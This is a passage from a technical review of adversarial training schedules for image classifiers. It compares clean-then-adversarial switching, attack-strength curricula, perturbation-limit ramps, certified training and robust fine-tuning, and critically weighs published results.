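The early-stopping rule that Gupta and colleagues used was not designed to prevent this problem. It waited until after the first learning-rate cut and then stopped training once the loss on clean test images had levelled off, by which time robust accuracy can already be falling. With early stopping, their joint WideResNet reached only 49.2%, 7.6 points below the best checkpoint of Rice and colleagues under the same attack and limit. Their staged network, at 53.6%, was also below that checkpoint. The two studies did not use identical training settings,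 but a joint baseline chosen for its robust accuracy might well have closed the gap with the staged network.

However, the delay removed adversarial epochs only from before the learning-rate cut, and robust overfitting mostly happens after it. In the full runs, both schedules had 55 adversarial epochs after the cut, so they had equally long to overfit at a low learning rate. If the staged network overfit less, it would have to be for another reason, such as having memorised less of the training set before the cut.

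The results are mixed on whether staged training reduces overfitting. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early stopping raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points with the joint schedule and 0.7 with the staged one, so the staged network seemed to overfit less, which explains most of its advantage. For the WideResNet, early stopping helped the staged schedule more, with a gain of 3.9 points compared with 0.7 for the joint schedule.

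Another possible explanation is that strong attacks early in training do some harm. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) reports better final robustness after replacing PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 epochs. Those epochs still used adversarial examples, so at least some of the benefit of a staged schedule may come from avoiding strong attacks early on rather than from training on clean images.

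*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and 20 million images from a generative model. Robust overfitting almost disappeared, and networks became more robust the longer they trained on adversarial examples, so short runs ended too soon. With that much data, replacing adversarial epochs with clean ones could lower robust accuracy.

### Switching after the learning rate has dropped

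Accuracy suffered when Gupta and colleagues switched to adversarial examples after the first learning-rate cut. They explain that the cut makes the network settle, so it can no longer adapt when the images change. They therefore advise against training a network to convergence on clean images and then switching.

Their learning-rate schedule shows how little room such a network has. The rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after epochs 100, 105 and 150. Adding up the learning rate over the remaining epochs gives a rough measure of how far the weights can still move. For a switch at epoch 86 the sum is

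$$14(0.1)+5(0.01)+45(0.001)+5(0.0001)\approx 1.50.$$

For a switch at epoch 100 it is only about 0.10, and at epoch 105 it is less than 0.05. A late switch therefore leaves fewer adversarial epochs, and each has much less effect. If the low learning rate is the real problem, a late switch should work when the rate stays higher for longer or goes back up.

Li and colleagues found in 2023 that a late switch can work. Based on the kernel measurements described earlier, they recommend introducing adversarial examples between epochs 110 and 140 of 200, after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. They report no loss of robustness under either PGD or AutoAttack. Their learning rate stays at 0.01 for 50 epochs, compared with five for Gupta and colleagues. The learning rates for the epochs after the switch add up to between 0.15 and 0.45, whereas the total was 0.10 or less in the runs that failed.

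An even later switch is harder to explain this way. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024), a paper mainly about an optimizer, includes an experiment that switches from clean to adversarial training at epoch 180. Averaged over five runs, robust error fell sharply and matched that of a network trained adversarially throughout, while clean error rose only slightly. If this experiment followed the paper's usual 200-epoch schedule, the learning rate had already dropped from 0.1 to 0.004 by the switch, and the rates for the last 20 epochs sum to only 0.08.

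So the total learning rate can't be the whole explanation. One difference is the constant rate of 0.004, which is four times what Gupta and colleagues used for most of their late adversarial epochs. Robust overfitting also matters more here, because a 20-epoch adversarial phase has much less time to overfit than a full run. This makes the final checkpoint of a jointly trained network easier to match than its best one.

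### Starting from a fully trained clean network

Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, starting either from random weights or from weights fully trained on clean examples. They tried four attacks, two that limit the change to each pixel and two that limit the total (Euclidean) length of the perturbation. The table shows robust accuracy under the attack used in training.

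| Attack in training and testing | Robust accuracy, random start | Robust accuracy, clean start | Clean accuracy, random start | Clean accuracy, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel, 4/255 | 61.4% | 61.9% | 82.3% | 83.9% |
| Per pixel, 8/255 | 45.7% | 46.0% | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Length 0.5 | 59.8% | 60.0% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Length 1 | 42.3% | 42.2% | 64.3% | 65.5% |

Robust accuracy differs by half a point or less between clean and random starts. Clean accuracy is 0.9 to 2.1 points higher after a clean start under all four attacks, and this consistency is more convincing than any one of the differences alone. But the clean phase seems to have been added to a normal adversarial phase, so longer training overall could explain some of the gain. The recipe for the attack with length 1 also raises the limit gradually over the first 10 epochs, so not all the random starts used a purely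 joint schedule.

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, shortened the adversarial phase to 10 epochs. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on clean images for 200 epochs, then continued on adversarial examples with a different optimizer and a new learning-rate schedule. In a later workshop version, Jeddi and colleagues give the learning rate in adversarial epoch $e$ as

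$$\text{rate}(e)=\begin{cases}0.0001\,e, & 1\le e\le 5,\\[2pt] 0.0005/2^{\,e-5}, & 6\le e\le 10.\end{cases}$$

The learning rate rises to 0.0005 in the fifth epoch and then halves every epoch. The slow start is meant to preserve what the network learned from clean images, and the fast decay gives the network little time to overfit. This report counts these as separate settings, and they avoid the problem Gupta and colleagues had with a converged network.

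On CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues reached 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD. They compare this with 87.25% and 45.84% for joint training, but that baseline uses a larger WideResNet, and its figures match those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. Rice and colleagues had already shown that early stopping alone improves the robust accuracy of joint training by more than this 5.9-point gap. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that basic training settings vary enough between studies to confound comparisons of methods.

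The comparison on CIFAR-100 is fairer because one of the baselines has the same architecture. Fine-tuning reached 68.15% clean and 23.29% robust accuracy, against 62% and 20.5% for joint training. Raising the training limit from 8/255 to 10/255 lowered the fine-tuned network's clean accuracy to 66.57% and raised its robust accuracy to 25.12%. That is a robust gain of about 1.8 points, compared with about 2.8 points from using fine-tuning instead of joint training. On ImageNet, tested at 2/255, fine-tuning gave a ResNet-50 higher clean accuracy than joint training (69.5% against 68.0%) but lower robust accuracy (43.0% against 45.0%).

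The claimed saving in computation also depends on already having a clean-trained network. Jeddi and colleagues report 486 minutes for their method on CIFAR-100 and about 5,000 for joint training, which is about ten times as long. The 486 minutes can't include clean training, because that took about 750 minutes for the same network. With clean training included, their method takes about 1,240 minutes, and the saving is roughly fourfold. The tenfold figure applies to someone who can download a clean-trained network.

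Starting from a better clean network also helped. Adding 500,000 extra images to the clean phase raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.7% to 52.8%, even though the adversarial phase used only the original dataset. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 first trained on a much larger image collection reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy. A joint schedule could also use the extra images, but running PGD on all of them would take far more computation.

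In the paper's best-controlled experiment, Jeddi and colleagues studied the length of the adversarial phase by fine-tuning one clean-trained ResNet-18 six times, halving the learning rate every 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 epochs. Keeping the rate high for longer improved robust accuracy on the training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the test images. A clean start therefore does not prevent robust overfitting, and some of the method's success must come from stopping after 10 epochs. These experiments all used the task the network had already learned, but an abrupt switch to adversarial examples can fail when the task changes too.

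Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, aimed instead to gain whatever robustness they could without losing any clean accuracy, for uses such as medical diagnosis, where mistakes on ordinary images matter most. After clean training, they fine-tuned for 50 epochs on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, then for 10 epochs on clean images only. Their attack changes only the pixels with the most influence on the prediction. Unusually, the attack's limit shrinks over the first 50 epochs.

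A ResNet-50 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. Robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 45.0% to 64.9% at a limit of 2/255, but only from 5.6% to 10.9% at 8/255. The gain at 8/255 was small partly because the attack used in training was much weaker than that. Ending on clean images may also have undone some of the robustness, as the purification theory would predict.

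The true figures could be lower, because Hou and colleagues used PGD steps of one twentieth of the limit, so 20 steps can move a pixel by at most the limit. If the attack starts at a random point, it can't move some pixels to the far end of their allowed range. That could explain why the clean-trained network kept 5.6% accuracy at 8/255, while both Jeddi and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li found essentially none.

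Hou and colleagues also ran their procedure with ordinary PGD instead of their own attack, which allows a comparison with joint training on the same architecture. Joint training gave 88.8% clean accuracy and 66.1% robust accuracy at 2/255, while the staged version gave 90.6% and 59.2%. The initial clean training may not explain this difference, because the staged version also mixed clean images into every adversarial batch, which could by itself raise clean accuracy and lower robustness.

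### Newer results and stronger attacks

Most of these comparisons use PGD, but AutoAttack has since become the standard test, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). Even the 100-step results of Gupta and colleagues are inconclusive, because Croce and Hein showed that PGD can get stuck no matter how many steps it takes. The AutoAttack check by Li and colleagues supports the view that clean images can replace many adversarial epochs with little loss of robustness. The evidence for the stronger claim, that this replacement makes a network more robust, still comes mostly from PGD tests.

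In the most direct recent test, *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained on clean images for the first 20 of 100 epochs and on adversarial ones for the rest. Clean accuracy improved, robust accuracy was comparable, and training took about 17% less time. This is close to the expected saving, since dropping ten-step PGD from a fifth of the epochs removes about 18% of the passes through the network. Across their experiments, the time saved ranged from 8% to 25%.

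Wang and colleagues think that clean training first brings the network to a stable state, from which it learns robustness faster. They support this with a mathematical bound on the final error under attack, but the derivation assumes that the error in the last round of training is no larger than the average over all rounds. This is doubtful in a staged run, because the average includes the clean rounds, where the error is much lower. If the error were 6% throughout 20 clean rounds and 50% throughout 80 adversarial ones, the average would be about 41%, below the final error. The experiments therefore support the method better than the bound does.

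They found that a clean phase of 10% to 30% of training worked best. Gupta and colleagues used about 55%, and Li and colleagues recommended a range equivalent to 55% to 70%. The figures differ partly because the studies had different aims. Gupta and colleagues wanted to postpone the attack for as long as they could without losing accuracy, which leads to a later switch than looking for the most accurate network.

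## Experiments that raise the strength of the attack gradually

A gradual schedule gives a network time to adapt to the attack, whereas an abrupt switch takes it from clean images to the full attack between one epoch and the next. Some schedules add PGD steps as training goes on, and others raise the perturbation limit. The published results range from no effect to cases where the network fails to train without a gradual schedule.

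### Adding PGD steps as the network improves

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, divided training into lessons. In lesson $l$ the network trains against PGD with $l$ steps of size $\varepsilon/l$, so lesson 0 is clean training. After every epoch they measured the share of validation images that the network classified correctly under every attack from 0 to $l$ steps. When this share had not risen for 10 epochs, they restored the best weights and began the next lesson. The last lesson had seven steps on CIFAR-10 and ten on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

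Networks trained this way became less robust to the attacks from earlier lessons. On SVHN, a ResNet-50 had almost 100% accuracy under six-step PGD after lesson 7, but less than 10% after lesson 9. A network that was robust to every perturbation within the limit would also be robust to the weaker attacks, so this one had probably learned to handle only the perturbations used in its training at the time.

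To prevent forgetting, Cai and colleagues mixed all the strengths up to the current one in equal shares. In lesson 7, for example, one eighth of each batch is clean, one eighth comes from one-step PGD, and so on up to seven steps. They also rounded each pixel to one of 16 levels before classifying an image. The table shows how each change affected a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "All attacks" means that an image counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under PGD with up to 100 steps, an optimisation-based attack, and attacks made without access to the network's weights.

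| Training | PGD with up to 7 steps | All attacks | All attacks, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 45.78% | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Curriculum | 67.48% | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 73.36% | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without rounding, the curriculum lowered accuracy under all attacks by about 4 points. Batch mixing fixed the forgetting but left the network with almost no resistance to attacks stronger than those used in training. This looks much like catastrophic overfitting, although the training attack here had several steps.

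The reported gain of about 20 points therefore depends on rounding. Cai and colleagues argue that rounding leaves so few possible inputs that strong and weak attacks mostly find the same ones. But rounding also turns the network's output into a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the gain may instead come from gradient attacks missing harmful changes that exist. Other researchers had already broken rounding when it was the only defence. The attacks made without access to the weights partly guard against this error, but adversarial images made for one network often fail on another.

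### Measuring how nearly an attack has converged

The number of steps is only a rough guide to an attack's strength, because extra steps can overshoot. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* proposes a more direct measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If $x^0$ is the clean image, $x^k$ the image after $k$ steps and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x^k$, then

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x-x^k,\, g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k-x^0,\, g\rangle.$$

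This is how much more the attacker could increase the loss within the limit if the slope stayed as it is at $x^k$. A value of zero means that, judging by the slope, the attacker cannot increase the loss any further.

The two-pixel image from the explanation of PGD shows how this works. The limit is 8 and the step size 5. After three steps the pixels have changed by 8 and −5, and the gradient is (0.11, −0.06), so

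$$c = 8(0.11+0.06) - \big(8(0.11)+5(0.06)\big) = 1.36-1.18 = 0.18.$$

| Attack | Changes to the two pixels | Loss | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| PGD, 1 step | 5, 5 | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 8, 0 | 1.48 | 0.48 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 8, −5 | 1.78 | 0.18 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 8, −8 | 1.96 | 0.00 |
| FGSM | 8, 8 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

The FGSM image's high FOSC correctly indicates a poor attack, even though both pixels have moved as far as the limit allows. FOSC can rise briefly while the attack improves, as at the second step. A more serious weakness is that FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so a low value can mean either a strong attack or a network whose gradients give the attacker no direction to follow.

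For an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. The paper takes this as a sign that the network overfits to strong attacks early in training. But a barely trained network may also have small gradients, which lower FOSC whether or not the attack is unusually strong.

The run that replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs tested the overfitting idea. It improved the attack's convergence late in training, in addition to the gain in robustness described earlier. The share of training examples with FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. The result supports using weaker attacks early, whatever explains the low FOSC values.

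The paper's dynamic schedule applies this idea throughout training. Each image's attack stops as soon as its FOSC falls to a threshold, which on CIFAR-10 shrinks over the first 100 of 120 epochs:

$$c_t = \max\big(0.5\,(1-t/100),\; 0\big).$$

At epoch 10 the threshold is 0.45, so an attack on the two-pixel image would stop after one step. At epoch 50 the threshold is 0.25, and the attack would take three steps. From epoch 100 on, it would need all four. The attack takes more steps on images where it converges more slowly, up to ten.

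The table compares this schedule with ordinary PGD training and with the curriculum of Cai and colleagues. The last column is for a 30-step C&W attack, which uses a different loss from ordinary PGD.

| Network | Schedule | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | Ordinary | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight layers | Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
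| WideResNet | Ordinary | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The curriculum barely changed robust accuracy under PGD and lowered it under C&W, which is more evidence that Cai and colleagues' large gain came from combining the curriculum with rounding. The dynamic schedule did better, but its advantage over ordinary training shrank from 2 or 3 points under PGD to less than 1 under C&W. The advantage also shrank as the training limit fell towards 2/255, where the attacker's problem is easier and PGD converges well anyway.

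AutoAttack did not exist when these papers came out. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* later used it to test a related method, friendly adversarial training, which stops each attack soon after it has fooled the network. The method allows the attack one more step after each of two chosen epochs, such as 40 and 70 of 110. On a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, it raised clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points and lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by about 1 point or less, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 to 3 points. Part of that loss may come from the training attack staying relatively weak to the end. Still, the dynamic schedule's small advantage under PGD might also disappear under AutoAttack.

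### Raising the perturbation limit

Early adversarial training methods rarely started with a weak attack and strengthened it gradually. *Bag of Tricks* lists the settings of 21 methods, and only two did this. One was the curriculum of Cai and colleagues, and the other raised the limit on the perturbation from 0 to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs.

*Bag of Tricks* compared ramps of 10, 15 and 20 epochs with a constant limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, keeping all other settings the same. It evaluated the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD, which removes most of the effect of robust overfitting. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell with every ramp, by 0.03 to 0.34 points for a ResNet-18 and by 0.13 to 0.49 for a WideResNet. Clean accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points, but all these differences are small enough that they could easily be chance.

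Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) found a much larger effect in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, with fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network. Their small transformer, XCiT-N12, trained poorly in the first few epochs of adversarial training. They tried ramps of several lengths on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. They measured robust accuracy with the first of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

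| Ramp length | None | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 30.48% | 32.86% | 33.84% | 34.88% | 34.54% |
| Clean accuracy | 48.46% | 52.04% | 54.62% | 56.10% | 56.12% |

Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from the first 10 epochs of ramp. On the full ImageNet, though, a 10-epoch ramp raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a larger transformer, XCiT-S12, only from 28.70% to 29.36%. The test used 5,000 images, which gives the difference a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so the ramp may have had no effect. Weaker data augmentation (random alterations such as blending two images) then added 9.42 points, and changing the weight decay added 3.00.

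Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that ramps help networks with few built-in assumptions about images but not ResNets, which have more. Their results fit this only partly, because the ramp helped one transformer far more than the other. The two runs also differ in at least network size and dataset size. XCiT-N12 has 3 million parameters and XCiT-S12 has 26 million, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that small networks can fail when trained against strong attacks from the start. One run used the full ImageNet, which is ten times larger than the other run's dataset, so each epoch contains about ten times as many updates and a slow start does less harm.

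Convolutional networks can also be hard to train, and a ramp doesn't always help. ConvNeXt-T failed to train with heavy augmentation whether or not the limit was ramped, but trained well with light augmentation. A ramp may also be unnecessary where another setting solves the same problem. An earlier group had reported that adversarial training of the transformer DeiT-S collapsed with heavy augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues trained it to 32.70% accuracy under AutoAttack without ramping the limit, and they think this worked because they raised the learning rate over 10 epochs instead of five.

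In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) found the clearest evidence for a ramp, at an unusually large limit. On CIFAR-10, PGD training failed with a constant limit of 24/255 but succeeded when they raised the limit from zero over 50 epochs. At 8/255 and 16/255, the ramp did about as well as a constant limit or better.

They explain this through the margin, which is the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. If the training limit is smaller than the margin, adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin, so the network becomes harder to fool. If the limit is larger, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin may not grow. For example, suppose a change of 2/255 is enough to fool the network, but the training limit is 24/255. Reducing the loss at a distance of 24/255 doesn't necessarily move the decision boundary at 2/255. Margins are small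 early in training, so raising the limit gradually gives them time to grow.

Ding and colleagues propose max-margin adversarial training, which sets a separate perturbation size for each image. Images that the network misclassifies stay clean. For a correctly classified image, the attack runs PGD, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the classification changes. Training uses the image at that point unless its margin exceeds a chosen maximum. While the network is poorly trained, many images stay clean, and each image's perturbation grows as the network improves. Ding and colleagues report that this method matched the best PGD-trained networks without a carefully chosen perturbation limit.

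Ramps may help mainly when the full attack is too hard for the network at the start, which would explain the conflicting results. On this account, a ResNet trained for 110 epochs can handle a limit of 8/255 without a ramp, so adding one helps little. A limit of 24/255 is too strong, and 4/255 may be too strong for a very small transformer trained on heavily altered images. This is only a conjecture, because the studies differ in network, dataset, training attack and ramp length. Testing it would require an experiment that varies the limit and the network size separately, with and without a ramp.

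### Training for provable robustness

Ramps matter more in certified training, which aims for a proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer. PGD can't provide such a proof, since a better attack might succeed where it failed. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, instead calculated a range for every value inside the network. Each pixel starts with a range of $\varepsilon$ on either side of its value. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$, the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each range become

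$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1}+b, \qquad r_k = |W|\,r_{k-1}.$$

The half-widths use the absolute values of the weights because the calculation lets each input take its worst value independently. The resulting range always contains the true value but is often far too wide. If two neurons always have the same value, between −1 and 1, their difference is zero, but the interval method gives a range from −2 to 2.

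These errors build up from layer to layer. In an untrained network whose neurons each add 100 inputs with random weights of 0.1 or −0.1, positive and negative terms largely cancel, so signals of size 1 stay at about size 1. The half-widths can't cancel, so they grow tenfold per layer. If we ignore the activation functions, a limit of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes a half-width of 31 after three layers. A range of ±31 around signals of size 1 contains almost no information about the correct class. Training can narrow the range most easily by shrinking the weights, but this also removes what the network needs to tell images apart. With a limit a thousand times smaller, the half-width would be only 0.031 and the range would be informative.

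Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary training and phase in the worst case. Their loss is

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat z(\varepsilon),y\big),$$

where $z$ is the network's normal output for the clean image. In the worst-case output $\hat z(\varepsilon)$, the correct class has its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. Two values change during training. The weight $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 1/2, and $\varepsilon$ rises from zero to its target. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the two outputs are equal and the loss is the ordinary clean loss. Gowal and colleagues found that the change in $\kappa$ helped clean accuracy, but they describe the ramp of $\varepsilon$ as necessary.

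PGD training does not have this problem at the start, because PGD produces real inputs within the limit, and their loss can never exceed the true worst case. The FOSC measurements also suggest that PGD converges especially well in the early epochs, when interval bounds are loosest. An untrained network can therefore learn something from PGD at the full limit, but very little from interval bounds.

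With the whole method, Gowal and colleagues reduced verified error, the share of test images without a proof of robustness, from 78.22%, the best earlier result, to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On MNIST at a limit of 0.3, it fell from 19.32% to 8.05%. These figures compare complete methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the ramp, but they show that a network can learn weights that give much tighter interval bounds than its initial weights do. Later work has tried to shorten the ramp. Given the argument about widths, one way to do so may be to choose initial weights that keep the ranges from growing so fast.

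### Recent schedules

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, use a ramp to make the adversarial images change less abruptly early in training. Their data are long-tailed, which means that a few classes contain most of the images. Each class has its own limit $\varepsilon_y$, larger for rare classes, and the limit at update $t$ of $T$ is

$$\varepsilon_y^{(t)} = \min\Big(\frac{t-1}{\beta T},\,1\Big)\,\varepsilon_y.$$

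The setting $\beta$ is the fraction of training that the ramp takes up. One example on CIFAR-10 uses $\beta = 0.8$, so the limit is at its full size only for the last fifth of training. The ramps in *Bag of Tricks* took up at most 18% of training.

Zhang and colleagues justify their method with an upper bound on the final network's loss under attack. The bound combines the losses during training with the distance between the adversarial images from each update and those from the next. A smaller limit keeps all adversarial images close to the clean ones, which reduces the largest possible distance between successive sets. Zhang and colleagues keep the limit small in early updates because those updates change the network most.

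However, the bound gives weak support for this choice. If all updates have equal weight, the distance at update 100 counts a hundred times as much as the distance at update 1. The theorem also allows all the weight to go on the last update, and early changes then drop out of the bound. The case for an early ramp therefore has to come from the experiments.

There, longer ramps improved robust accuracy up to a point, after which clean accuracy kept rising but robust accuracy fell. The full method, with both the ramp and the class-specific limits, raised AutoAttack accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 from 26.15% to 27.49% for ordinary adversarial training, and from 34.57% to 37.49% for AT-BSL, a method designed for classes of uneven size. Zhang and colleagues did not test the ramp on balanced data, where *Bag of Tricks* found no benefit from much shorter ramps. A long ramp also leaves less time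 at the full limit, which could reduce robust overfitting when rare classes have few training images.

A ramp of the limit alone saves no computation. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, made the early attacks cheaper instead. They noticed that the signals inside a network change little from one PGD step to the next. Their attack therefore reuses a layer's previous output whenever the layer's input has changed by less than a fraction $\rho$. In training, $\rho$ starts at 0.1 and falls to zero over $N = 200$ epochs:

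$$\rho(t) = 0.1\cdot\frac{e^{-\lambda t/N}-e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the threshold is about 0.054 at epoch 50, 0.027 at epoch 100 and 0.010 at epoch 150. So the attacks are approximate at first and become exact by the end, while the perturbation limit stays constant.

On CIFAR-10 this schedule nearly matched the best clean and robust accuracy of ordinary PGD training with under 30% of the computation. That figure includes only the layer operations the attack carries out in full. The backward pass must still go through layers whose outputs the attack reuses, so training time probably falls by less than 70%.

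Robust accuracy fell sharply between epochs 25 and 50, then recovered as the attack became more exact. Stopping training during that dip would leave a network much less robust than one trained with ordinary PGD. Like the FGSM experiment, the recovery suggests that early attacks can be weak as long as later ones are strong.

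## Fine-tuning experiments: clean or robust pretrained models as the starting point

People who need a robust image classifier usually start with a network that someone else pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, rather than with random weights, and train it further on a much smaller dataset of their own. In robust fine-tuning, this second stage uses adversarial examples. If the pretraining used only clean images, the overall schedule is staged, with an abrupt switch to adversarial training and a change of task at the same time. If the pretraining was also adversarial, the schedule is close to a joint one.

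Ngnawé and colleagues note that nearly all widely used public models have had only clean pretraining, partly because robust pretraining takes so much compute. It therefore matters in practice how much robustness a user loses by starting from one of these models and whether a better schedule can recover it.

### The case for robust pretraining, 2019 to 2024

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) made an early case for pretraining on downsampled ImageNet. Its robustness experiments excluded 64×64 images because nobody then knew whether adversarial training would work at that size.

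Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, compared clean and adversarial pretraining. They pretrained networks without labels on one of three puzzles, such as working out how far an image had been rotated, then fine-tuned them to classify CIFAR-10 images under PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 47.2% without pretraining. Averaged over the three puzzles, it was 50.8% after clean pretraining and 50.4% after adversarial pretraining. Chen and colleagues credit adversarial pretraining mainly with speeding up fine-tuning, but clean pretraining sped it up about as much. Both roughly halved the 99 epochs needed without pretraining.

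Those runs used the same images in both stages, but robust pretraining has a clearer advantage when the second task is new. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 at 8/255 from three starting points. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Starting weights | Caltech256 (objects) | CUB-200 (bird species) | Stanford Dogs (breeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
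| Random | 49.0%, 31.8% | 12.4%, 3.7% | 7.3%, 3.6% |
| Clean ImageNet | 64.7%, 39.9% | 53.3%, 19.7% | 42.0%, 13.3% |
| Adversarial ImageNet | 75.9%, 48.4% | 65.7%, 26.6% | 60.1%, 19.8% |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, robust pretraining improved robust accuracy on the new task compared with starting from random weights, but clean pretraining alone gave between about half and 70% of that gain. They nevertheless call robust pretraining "indispensable" to robustness on the new task.

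*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a robust pretrained model is necessary. Its evidence is strongest for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which saves memory by training only a small part of the network or a few added weights. One such method, LoRA, learns small matrices that adjust the pretrained weights. The table gives the paper's robust accuracy results for ViT-Base, a vision transformer, after adversarial training at 8/255.

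| Weights trained in the second stage | CIFAR-10, clean start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech256, clean start | Caltech256, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.5% | 51.6% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| LoRA matrices and last layer | 47.7% | 56.3% | 1.1% | 45.2% |
| Last layer only | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 48.2% |

The failures in the bottom row fit the purification theory, because adversarial training can't remove a dense mixture from a frozen layer. The theory also predicts that frozen layers should keep robustness they already have. Hua and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a robust Swin, another vision transformer, on clean images. On Caltech256, robust accuracy was 47.1% when they trained only the last layer and 0.2% when they trained all the weights.

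More clean data did not seem to help. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, learned from about two billion pairs, but when Hua and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a CLIP transformer on Caltech256, its robust accuracy was only 5.3%. However, they used the full perturbation limit from the first step, which matters a great deal.

### How the full limit delays learning

Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned six clean-pretrained networks, namely ViT-Base, Swin-Base, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Base, and CLIP versions of ViT and ConvNeXt. The five datasets were Caltech256, CUB-200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars (196 car models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). In every run, they trained all the weights for 50 epochs, using a seven-step version of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD as the training attack.

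With clean fine-tuning, accuracy on validation images rose from the first epoch. With a fixed perturbation limit of 4/255, it didn't pass 5% until around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and some time after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy (correlation above 0.9). Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the delay lowers accuracy by leaving too few epochs for learning the task. But a hard task could cause both the delay and the low accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that the delay is the cause.

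In experiments with ViT and Swin, adversarial fine-tuning with even small perturbation limits lowered clean accuracy compared with clean fine-tuning, by up to 14 points at 1/255 and by at least 10 points at 4/255.

One likely cause is that the clean and adversarial objectives conflict. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2024), in *AutoLoRa*, found that the two losses pull a pretrained network's features in very different directions. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned Swin on Cars at a fixed limit, the adversarial loss hardly improved for the first 20 epochs and the clean loss stayed almost as high. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, in *LORE*, also report that adversarial fine-tuning of image networks is often unstable early on and that this lowers clean accuracy.

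### The two-hinge ramp

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose is to learn the task first and then raise the limit gradually. The fraction of the target limit in epoch $t$ is

$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0, & t < T_1,\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}, & T_1 \le t < T_2,\\[6pt] 1, & t \ge T_2, \end{cases}$$

with $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$. At epoch 20 this gives

$$\alpha(20) = \frac{20-12}{37-12} = 0.32,$$

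so the limit is 1.28/255 for a target of 4/255, or 2.56/255 for a target of 8/255. Only the last 13 epochs use the full limit. If the code skips the attack while the limit is zero, the schedule also saves a little over a fifth of the passes through the network.

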